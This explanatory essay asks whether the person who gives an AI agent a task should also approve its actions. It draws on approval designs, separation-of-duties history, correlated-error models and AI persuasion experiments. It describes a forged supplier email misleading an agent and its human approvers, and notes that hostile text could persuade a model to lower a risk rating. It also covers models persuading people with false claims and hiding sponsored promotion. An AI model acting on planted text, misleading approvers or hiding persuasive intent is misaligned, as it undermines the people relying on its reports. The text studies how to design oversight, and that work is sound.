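# Should the person who gave an AI agent a task also approve its actions?

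## The approval step and who can hold it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages or moves money, then uses the result to choose its next step. Many agents wait for a person's approval before taking a consequential step. The requester is the person who gave the agent its task, and the approver is whoever must say yes before a proposed action goes ahead. They are usually the same person, which takes little extra effort because the requester is already at the screen and knows what they wanted. But the requester has also been talking with the agent, sometimes for hours, and may have adopted its mistakes.

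### Between proposal and execution

A language model cannot pay an invoice or delete a file directly. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and the values to run it with, and ordinary software then runs the function. The approval step comes after the request and before the function runs. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual page for a toolkit for building agents, describes the sequence. The software checks each tool call against a policy that the developer wrote. If the policy requires review, the software pauses the agent and saves its state so that a person can respond later. That person can approve the call, edit its values, or reject it with a reason. If the tool's only job is to ask the user a question, the person can reply in the tool's place. In the manual's example, a user tells an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The agent can read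 the orders table immediately, but the deletion waits for approval, and the approver sees the exact database command, including a cut-off date of 1 January 2025.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical approval prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and up to four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this; yes, and let an AI model review from now on; and no. The second and third options approve the command and also determine who, if anyone, will check later actions.

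Most agent actions never reach an approval prompt. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises builders to sort actions by risk. Under its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk ones run while an operator gets a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for explicit human approval. One reason not to send every action to a person, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is that the person starts to rubber-stamp them. A large bank transfer clearly belongs in the top tier, so it is a useful example.

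### An overdue invoice

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to settle an overdue invoice from a regular supplier. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a forged email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. It confidently tells the clerk that the supplier has changed banks and proposes to pay 48,000 euros to the new account. The clerk has no particular reason to doubt this and now believes it too. The clerk then sees a prompt showing the payee, amount and account number, and must choose yes or no.

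The case is invented, but accounts departments are a common target. In *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson describes a fast-growing fraud of the 2010s in which criminals sent tailored phishing emails to accounts staff at medium-sized firms and took over their machines. American companies usually had no redress if they didn't notice a fraudulent payment by the next day. A check made after such a payment has gone out may therefore be of little use.

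Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A clerk with this bias would accept the agent's account of the email without opening the supplier's file. But the clerk could also read the approval prompt carefully and still say yes, because every line agrees with what the agent has already led them to believe.

### What a yes has to cover

Whoever approves an agent's action has to judge whether it is what the requester asked for and whether it is correct, safe and allowed. The requester is the authority on the first question, since nobody else knows what they had in mind. They have no special authority on the second, and after a long conversation with the agent they may be a worse judge than a colleague who wasn't part of it.

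The answers to these questions differ for three kinds of mistake. An intent error is a proposal that the requester did not want. LangChain's deletion example could easily contain one, because the user said "old orders", the agent supplied the date, and only the user can say whether an order from December 2024 counts as old. In the accounts office, an agent might propose to pay all of the supplier's open invoices when the clerk meant one. The clerk would notice immediately, but a manager who has only the wording of the request might well find the proposal a reasonable interpretation.

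A fact error is a proposal that fits the request but rests on a false belief about the world. The forged email produces one. The clerk wanted the supplier's invoice paid and the agent proposes to pay it, so the clerk can honestly answer yes to the first question. Answering the second takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as the bank details already on file or a call to a phone number the firm had before the email arrived. The clerk could make that call but believes there is no need. The main argument for bringing in another approver is that someone who has not heard the agent's explanation will find the new account number odd. But an independent approver is useful only if they know something about the supplier or can see its records.

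When a request is harmful, the agent does what the requester wants, but that action is wrong or forbidden. The clerk might invent a supplier and have the agent pay it, or might, with no dishonest purpose, want to push a payment through without the purchase order the firm requires. The requester's approval is no safeguard in either case because the requester already wants the payment made, so someone else has to be able to refuse it.

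Builders do not know in advance which of the three kinds of mistake a proposal contains, so they cannot send each proposal to the right person. They have to choose an approval arrangement for proposals that will include all three kinds.

### Four designs

LangChain's policy specifies which tools pause and which answers the software accepts, but not who must give them. The available building blocks typically leave this open. AWS lets builders choose. Its built-in confirmation feature suits interactive applications in which the end user is also the approver, while a mechanism that sends the request to a queue or mailbox suits workflows with separate reviewers. In T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL*, when an approval policy is configured, an ordinary user who triggered an action may approve it only if the builder has explicitly switched self-approval on.

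In the requester-approves design, the requester is the only approver. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way, and so does the invoice case as described above.

An independent approver is someone who did not set the task and took no part in the conversation with the agent. The payments company Stripe sells a control that comes close to this. Under its *Set up two-party approvals*, a sensitive action stops until a designated reviewer approves it, and users cannot approve their own requests. Stripe supplies default rules for outbound payments and transfers that an agent starts, provided the firm has tagged the agent's access key as an agent's. With those rules on, the 48,000 euros would be held until a reviewer answered, and the request would lapse after 14 days without an answer. Software teams apply the same idea to pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review before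 joining the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a requester's own approval of the agent's pull request does not count towards the required number.

How much an independent approver adds depends on what they are shown. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action, and recommends also sending the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. This is sound advice in general, but in the invoice case the agent's reasoning repeats the forger's story, so a manager who reads it first starts from the clerk's conclusion. Showing the manager the old and new account numbers side by side would help more than a fluent explanation of why the number had changed.

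Under dual approval, both the requester and an independent approver must approve the action. The clerk vouches for the invoice and the amount, the manager vouches for the account, and either can stop the payment. Of the human arrangements, only this one puts both questions to people well placed to answer them, but it takes two people's time. AWS lists approval by several reviewers as an option for financial transactions, data deletion and external communications, though it does not require the requester to be one of them.

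The remaining design gives the decision to a separate AI model. OpenAI describes *Auto-review*, a feature of its coding agent Codex, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant": the agent's limits stay the same, but a second agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to cross them. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Anthropic has made review by a second model the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, but advises against relying on it in place of review for sensitive operations. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards a project's required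 approvals, if the project turns the option on. Microsoft is previewing approval chains in which people and AI models handle successive stages.

A model that reviews the clerk's payment has no stake in the conversation and no reason to rush. But it may read the same forged email, which is among the tool results, and it can't ring the supplier because its checks are read-only. AWS sees a related danger one step earlier, in deciding which actions need approval. It tells builders to make fixed rules the authority for that decision, not a language model exposed to the same untrusted content, because hostile text could persuade the model to lower the risk rating. A rule that sends every first payment to a new account to a person for approval would flag the forged invoice, however convincing the text was.

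### Two clerks, two keys

The independent approver is based on separation of duties, the rule that no single person may both start and authorise a sensitive action. The rule is much older than computers. Anderson connects it with the growth of medieval trading firms, which became too large for one family to supervise and had to hire managers from outside. Firms responded to the risk of fraud with double-entry bookkeeping, which is known from the records of Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo. They posted each transaction to two books, which different clerks kept in all but the smallest firms, so most frauds required at least two people to collude.

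People guarding valuables applied the same idea with locks and keys. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes an 1855 gold shipment from London to Paris in safes with two locks and two different keys. Thieves copied both keys with help from inside the railway and stole the gold. Safe-deposit vaults later split access between the bank and the customer, but by 1904 a committee of American bankers was complaining that attendants handled both keys while the customer was at times out of sight. This let one person open a lock meant to require two. An approval prompt can similarly stay in place after it has stopped requiring a second person.

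In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computer security as "separation of privilege", crediting the observation to Roger Needham. Once different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. Protection against deception depends on a lie told to one keyholder not also reaching the other. When the requester approves the invoice, the agent could be said to hold one key and the clerk the other, but the forged email has deceived both.

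In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, turned the bookkeepers' practice into a formal model. As Anderson summarises it, nobody edits a protected record such as a ledger directly. Approved procedures make every change and write it to a log that users can add to but not alter. Each permission ties together a person, a procedure and a record, and the permissions as a whole must enforce an "appropriate" separation of duties, but the model does not define "appropriate". Nash and Poland, of the firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions that includes separation of duties but does not meet the model's rules. Anderson also points out that the model keeps the books in balance without making the transactions correct, and that it would not stop anyone from paying money into the wrong bank account, as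 the clerk did.

Anderson distinguishes dual control from functional separation, and the distinction is also relevant to agents. In dual control, two people jointly authorise the same transaction. In functional separation, people handle different parts of it: one clerk raises the purchase order, another records the delivery, a third matches the invoice against both, and a manager signs the cheque. Anderson thinks functional separation is often more important because it divides knowledge as well as access. A second approver who looks at the same prompt as the clerk provides dual control. A colleague who maintains the supplier records and compares the proposed account with them adds information that neither the clerk nor the agent had, which looks like a much stronger defence against a forged email.

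All these rules require a certain number of people, and it is unclear whether an agent counts as one. Accountability means having to explain and answer for a decision. An employer can demand that of a clerk or a manager, but not meaningfully of an agent. Computer systems, however, assign responsibility to whatever holds the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder call that entity the principal and define it as the "unit of accountability". An agent with its own access key can therefore count as a separate party. Stripe permits two-party rules for agents' actions even on an account with a single user, because it treats the agent's key as an actor independent of the administrator. The administrator can then give the agent a task and approve the payment it proposes, so the requester is still the approver. A firm with more staff can avoid this by naming as reviewers only people who do not give the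 agent its tasks.

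## What the theory predicts when approvers share errors

Dual approval is useful to the extent that the second person catches what the first lets through. How often they do depends on how good each person is at judging actions and whether they tend to be wrong about the same ones. Reliability engineers and economists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, and most of their results apply to the clerk and the manager with the 48,000-euro invoice.

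An approver's miss rate is the share of bad actions that they approve. If the first approver has miss rate m₁, the second has miss rate m₂, and an action goes ahead only when both say yes, the chance that a bad action gets through is

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + r·√( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here r is the correlation between the two approvers' misses. It is zero when one approver's miss doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. It is positive when they make correlated errors, meaning they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict from their separate miss rates.

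Suppose the requester misses 60% of bad actions and an independent approver misses 40%. These numbers are illustrative, though experiments have measured real miss rates. If the misses are unrelated, both approvers miss 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the bad actions, so about a quarter go ahead. A correlation of r between their misses adds r × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.24r, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate to 0.36. The joint rate can't exceed 0.40, because every action that both miss is one the independent approver misses. It reaches that limit at r = 2/3, where the requester catches none of the bad actions that the independent approver misses.

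The second approver usually sees only what the first has passed, so correlated errors raise the second approver's miss rate. If their errors are unrelated, the manager misses 40% of the bad payments that the clerk passes. At r = 0.5, the manager misses 60% of them (the clerk misses 60% of all bad payments, and both miss 36%). The manager's skill hasn't changed, but the clerk has already stopped many of the easy ones. A firm that tested the manager on a general sample of bad payments and found a 40% miss rate would therefore overestimate how many the manager will catch after the clerk.

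*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this calculation to grade audits of AI agents. When the agent and its auditor have the same miss rate, the chance that both miss an error rises from the square of that rate when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) to the rate itself when they are perfectly correlated (r = 1). At r = 1, the auditor catches nothing the agent missed.

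A panel of n checkers with an average correlation of r between pairs is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models that were classifying text, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Classifying text is a different job from approving payments, but people who work separately share errors too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Ghanem and Al-Bander, 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification failed together far more often than independence would predict.

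### One forged email, two readers

Approvers' errors can be correlated even if they never confer, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. With agents, errors can also be correlated more directly, when both approvers receive the same misleading account.

The clerk and the manager could be independent in the narrow sense that the manager's chance of approving any particular payment does not depend on what the clerk said. But if both rely on the agent's account, both become much more likely to miss a bad payment when the email behind that account is forged. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) splits the covariance of two reviewers' errors into two parts. The first is the covariance that remains once we know whether the shared source is sound. The second comes from the shared source itself, and it can be large even when the first is zero.

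He and Yu propose counting the fewest faulty sources that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If the clerk and the manager both read the agent's summary, the count is one, because the forged email alone could mislead them both. If the manager instead compares the account number with the supplier's file, the count is two, since the forger would have to corrupt the file as well. If three of five reviewers must approve and three read the same out-of-date feed, the count is still one. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase the count. The measure is deliberately cautious, because a reviewer may see through a false source, and it gives no probabilities.

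Jury models have a similar limit. In Condorcet's classical model, a majority of independent jurors who are each right more often than not becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors normally share one body of evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy then approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If one supplier email in twenty would fool even a fully competent reader, having a hundred people read each email will not bring the error rate below one in twenty.

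Ghanem and Al-Bander put the idea in a form that suits approvals better than it suits majority votes. Let g be the chance of a fault that all checkers sharing the same components will miss, and q the chance that a given checker misses a fault of another sort. The chance that a fault escapes k such checkers is g + (1 − g)·qᵏ. Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change g. In their example, an agent matches invoices against purchase orders and delivery records, and one of the faults is a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. A second agent with the same model and tools may well miss it too, but a fixed rule that repeats the match will find it. They inferred this from the design and did not run the agents.

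A checker who makes different errors from the author still needs something to check the work against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this point about AI reviewers of AI-written code. A reviewing model from another company was trained differently, so its errors overlap less with those of the model that wrote the code, but without a specification it can only compare code with code. A manager who receives only the agent's summary is in much the same position.

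### Different blind spots

So far r has been zero or positive. It can also be negative, when one approver tends to catch the actions that the other tends to miss. This might be true of a requester and an independent approver, since the requester knows what they asked for and the independent approver may know more about the world outside the conversation.

In an invented example, five of ten bad actions are intent errors and five are fact errors. The requester catches 80% of the intent errors and 10% of the fact errors. The independent approver, who has access to the relevant records, catches 20% of the intent errors and 60% of the fact errors. In the last two rows of the table, the same approver sees only the agent's summary, and the share of fact errors they catch falls to 20%.

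| Who approves | Intent errors caught (of 5) | Fact errors caught (of 5) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester alone | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Independent approver alone, with records | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Both, with records | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Independent approver alone, summary only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Both, summary only | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The rows for both approvers assume that, within each kind of error, one approver's misses are unrelated to the other's. For fact errors with records, the requester misses 90% and the independent approver misses 40%, so both miss 36% and together they catch 64%, or 3.2 of the five errors.

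Alone, the two approvers have overall miss rates of 55% and 60%. Two approvers with those rates and unrelated errors would catch 6.7 of the ten. These two catch 7.4 because their blind spots differ, which corresponds to an r of about −0.29 in the formula. Replacing the requester with a second independent approver of the same kind lowers the total to 6.0. Three such approvers catch 7.1, still fewer than the requester and one independent approver, so in this example different blind spots help more than an extra person.

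Most of this benefit is lost without the records. The independent approver adds 2.9 catches to the requester's 4.5 with records, but only 1.1 with the summary alone. Even 1.1 is too high if the summary makes the same false claims convincing to both of them. The few fact errors that the requester notices will then be among those that the independent approver notices anyway, and the joint total falls to 5.2.

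The mix of errors is as much a guess as the catch rates, and it determines which approver is better if there is only one. With these catch rates, the independent approver is better when intent errors make up less than about 45% of the total. The example also leaves out harmful requests, none of which the requester catches, so any that occur strengthen the case for having someone else approve.

Experimental data from simulated railway signalling programs show this pattern. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved. On faults in code that dealt with particular train routes, the readers missed 70% and the testers 29%. On the other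 faults, the readers missed 33% and the testers 55%. For the second program, two rounds of reading would leave 25.3% of faults undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%, but one of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods' misses were independent. On the first program, the faults that were hard for each method overlapped slightly, but one of each was still the best combination, leaving 19.9% undetected, against 23.5% for two rounds of reading and 28.2% for two of testing. The students worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculated from individual miss rates and assume that neither person influences the other.

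Littlewood and colleagues also prove that repeating one method never works better than it would if the rounds failed independently, and works worse whenever some faults are harder for that method than others. For example, if a check always misses the same half of all faults and catches the rest, two rounds still miss half, because the second misses the same faults as the first. If the rounds failed independently, they would miss only a quarter. When two methods are equally good if each is done twice, doing one of each is better than repeating either. But when one method is much stronger, repeating it can beat a mixed pair, so a second approver needs to be good as well as different from the first.

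The calculation also assumes that the second approver forms their own view. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models doctors who read breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. If the doctor studies the film before seeing the marks, the joint chance of overlooking a cancer is the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance term, as in the formula above. This simple model no longer holds if the doctor sees film and marks together, because the marks may change how the doctor reads the film. A manager who sees the clerk's approval on opening a request is closer to this second case.

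### A second veto also stops good payments

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers changes the mistakes an organisation makes. In what they call a hierarchy, a proposal has to win approval at each step in a series. In a polyarchy, any one approval is enough. A hierarchy wrongly accepts fewer proposals, such as forged payments, but wrongly rejects more, such as genuine payments. A polyarchy does the reverse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which builds on their work, restates the practical conclusion that the better structure depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

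If two approvers have the earlier miss rates of 60% and 40% and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to approve lets through 24% of bad actions, while requiring only one lets through 76%. If each approver also mistakenly refuses 5% of good actions, requiring both approvals blocks nearly 10% of good actions, while requiring only one blocks 0.25%.

A manager who holds every payment to an unfamiliar account will stop the forged invoice but also delay payment to an honest supplier that has just changed banks. A firm that requires dual approval accepts this trade-off, which looks worthwhile for 48,000 euros that may be very hard to recover. But a firm can accidentally turn its series into a polyarchy. If the clerk may resubmit a refused payment and a different manager picks it up, the forger needs only one of the managers to approve it.

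In the model, each decision is a single yes or no. In practice, approvers can often send an agent's proposal back for correction, so a wrong refusal tends to delay the transaction by hours rather than end it. Approval in series therefore has a smaller downside for agents than the theory implies, at least for work that can wait.

A series of approvers gives less protection against bad proposals when their errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's framework to correlated errors and proves that wrong acceptances under a unanimity rule rise steadily as errors on bad proposals become more correlated. As the correlation approaches one, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single member. If errors on good proposals are correlated too, wrong refusals fall at the same time. This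 could mislead a firm, because two approvers who share the same beliefs rarely disagree or hold anything up, so the arrangement seems to work smoothly. Li and Hai also show that when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

They tested their model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. About 82% of the improvement over simple majority voting came from setting the number of required approvals according to how serious each of the two mistakes is, and the other 18% came from allowing for correlation. These figures apply to how many votes to require from a given panel, not to who should be on it, but they are a reason to consider how serious each mistake is before refining an estimate of r.

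### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a reason why a competent manager might sensibly approve a payment without checking it, which probabilities do not explain. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. Each can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the best project, worth B. An uninformed superior does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to guess, because a guess might turn out much worse, and the proposal is worth αB on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of the superior's own effort,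 the expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The second term covers cases where the superior signs off on what the subordinate has decided. Rubber-stamping is the superior's best available choice in these cases because they don't know enough to make a better decision.

In the accounts office, the clerk has formal authority over the payment, but the agent has real authority because it has read the mailbox and the clerk has not. Since the agent got its information from the forged email, the forger effectively chooses which account is paid. Sending the same summary to a manager adds a second person with formal authority but leaves real authority with the agent. To shift real authority to the manager, the firm has to raise the manager's E by providing the supplier's file and enough time to open it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to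 subordinates, so a forger has reason to mark the invoice as urgent.

The clerk, however, knows better than the manager which invoice the clerk meant, so the manager is right to defer to the clerk on that point.

In the model, a human subordinate has private interests, such as a career, and puts less effort into learning when the superior is likely to overrule the proposal. An AI agent need not have these interests, but the advantage of being better informed still applies. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this point directly to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

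The effect on effort may still apply to the clerk. In the model, the subordinate's reward for becoming informed is proportional to 1 − E, so a clerk who expects a well-informed manager to check the account has less reason to check it first. Researchers have looked for this loss of effort in pairs of human checkers. Aghion and Tirole also note that when several superiors share the benefits of intervening, each has less reason to do so. Dual approval could have that effect if the clerk and the manager each assume that the other has made the phone call. Aghion and Tirole describe another problem, which arises when superiors can intervene only if they all agree. Dual approval avoids it because one refusal is enough to stop the action.

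### When another approver is worth the cost

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the cost of evaluation to their earlier analysis and asked how many evaluators an organisation should have. For a single extra approver, the answer comes down to whether the expected saving on each proposal exceeds the expected cost:

b · x · L > c + (1 − b) · f · D

On the left, b is the share of proposals that are bad, x is the extra share of bad proposals that the new approver catches, and L is the loss when a bad one goes through. On the right, c is the cost of the approver's time per proposal, f is the share of good proposals that the approver wrongly holds up, and D is the cost of each such delay. In the notation of the opening formula, x is m₁ − P(both miss), so correlated errors affect the decision by making x smaller.

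Suppose that one payment proposal in 1,000 is bad and each bad one loses 48,000 euros. Suppose also that the manager wrongly delays 2% of good payments at 50 euros each, which adds about 1 euro to the cost of reviewing each proposal. In the ten-action example, a manager who reads only the summary has x = 0.11. If reading it takes 5 euros' worth of time, the review saves 5.30 euros per proposal but costs 6, so it isn't worth having. Opening the supplier's records raises x to 0.29. Even if that doubles the time cost to 10 euros, the review is worth having, because it saves 13.90 euros per proposal and costs 11.

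These prices are also invented, and the result is sensitive to b. With records, the manager's review breaks even at a loss of about 38,000 euros if one proposal in 1,000 is bad. If one in 50 is bad, which might be more realistic for first payments to a new account, it breaks even at about 1,900 euros. A firm can therefore get more value from one manager's reviews by choosing which proposals to send them.

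*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Human review of a figure is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that the figure is wrong by more than the review cost divided by the loss from a wrong figure. This condition has no separate term for delay, though Lonkar notes that a practical version may need to allow for queues, correlated errors and mistakes that the reviewer introduces.

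The approver's time is easy to measure. The loss is fairly clear for a payment but much less clear for a deleted database or a leaked document. A firm can estimate f and D by following up the actions the approver refused. The rate of bad actions is harder to estimate because they are rare. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes the cases are independent, and invoices in a batch from one supplier are not.

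The extra catches are the hardest term to estimate. Measuring x requires bad actions on which both approvers' answers are known, and when both miss one, the firm finds out only after the money is gone, if at all. At one bad proposal in 1,000, a firm would need 100,000 proposals to collect 100 bad ones. Strigini and colleagues doubted whether the covariance could be estimated even for breast X-rays. A firm could plant bad proposals, as the signalling experiment planted faults, but approvers may then behave differently. Strigini and colleagues raise this problem for trials of X-ray readers, because cancers make up less than 1% of screening cases and a far larger share of trial cases. A manager who sees a planted forgery every morning is likely to be more alert than one who has not seen a forgery for a year.

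The value of x also changes as the workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety is highest when the software sends the reviewer only some of the actions. Past that point, more requests make the reviewer worse at judging the important ones. Adding the manager as an approver of routine payments can therefore lower the catch rate on large ones. The inequality leaves out this effect if the firm applies it to one kind of action at a time.

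Even a firm that knows nothing about x knows that it cannot exceed the requester's own miss rate, which is at most 1. So if b · L is smaller than c, even a perfect second approver would cost more than they saved. That holds when actions are considered separately, but an agent's mistakes can affect its later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example, although the basic expected harm per action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy sends about a fifth of actions to a person. That share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread, and the model's parameters are illustrative rather than estimated.

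## Experiments on how talking with an AI changes beliefs and choices

If an agent convinces a requester of something false, the requester may be a worse judge of its actions after the conversation than before it. Most experiments on AI influence concern politics, shopping or puzzles, and few resemble approving an agent's action. But they measure how much a short conversation can change someone's beliefs or choices, and they give some idea of how.

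### How far opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

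Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with the model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. An independent approver who reads the agent's written case is therefore also exposed to its influence, though probably less than a requester who has talked with the agent.

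*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Nobody told these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions on policy questions by about 14 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, although they had chosen the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

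The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by five to ten months after the conversation, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for approvals than for election campaigns, because an approval prompt usually appears minutes or hours after the agent's explanation, when most of the effect is presumably still there.

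### The number of claims

AI models seem to persuade people by giving them a lot of information. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across conditions.

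The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but the change in length and pace may have had its own effect. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

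The models' claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. But inaccuracy doesn't appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, a slightly larger share of its claims were false, but it was no more persuasive.

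Listeners in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell false claims from true ones, which is more worrying for approvals. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. An agent's report is also full of specific claims, such as file names, dates and amounts. If requesters are like these participants, they would rarely notice one false item among twenty true ones.

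### Choosing a book

Choosing a product is closer to approving an action than forming an opinion is. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five leading language models.

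| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
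| Chat, model instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference on its own, but the instruction to persuade more than doubled the share choosing sponsored books. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent weakened the persuasion, but four in ten participants still chose a sponsored book. The accuracy figures include participants who noticed nothing as zeros, and only 14.6% of participants in the hidden condition reported noticing any bias.

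Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had wanted it still did. This is limited evidence of stubbornness. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely as any other to suit the reader, and keeping it did not mean clinging to a mistake. The stakes were also tiny, since about two-thirds preferred the dollar from the start.

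The models rarely made anything up. The tactics most associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics, so the association may not be causal, but it fits a familiar kind of salesmanship. A requester would find these tactics hard to spot, because an agent can describe one option fully and two others in half a sentence each without saying anything false.

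### Telling people what they want to hear

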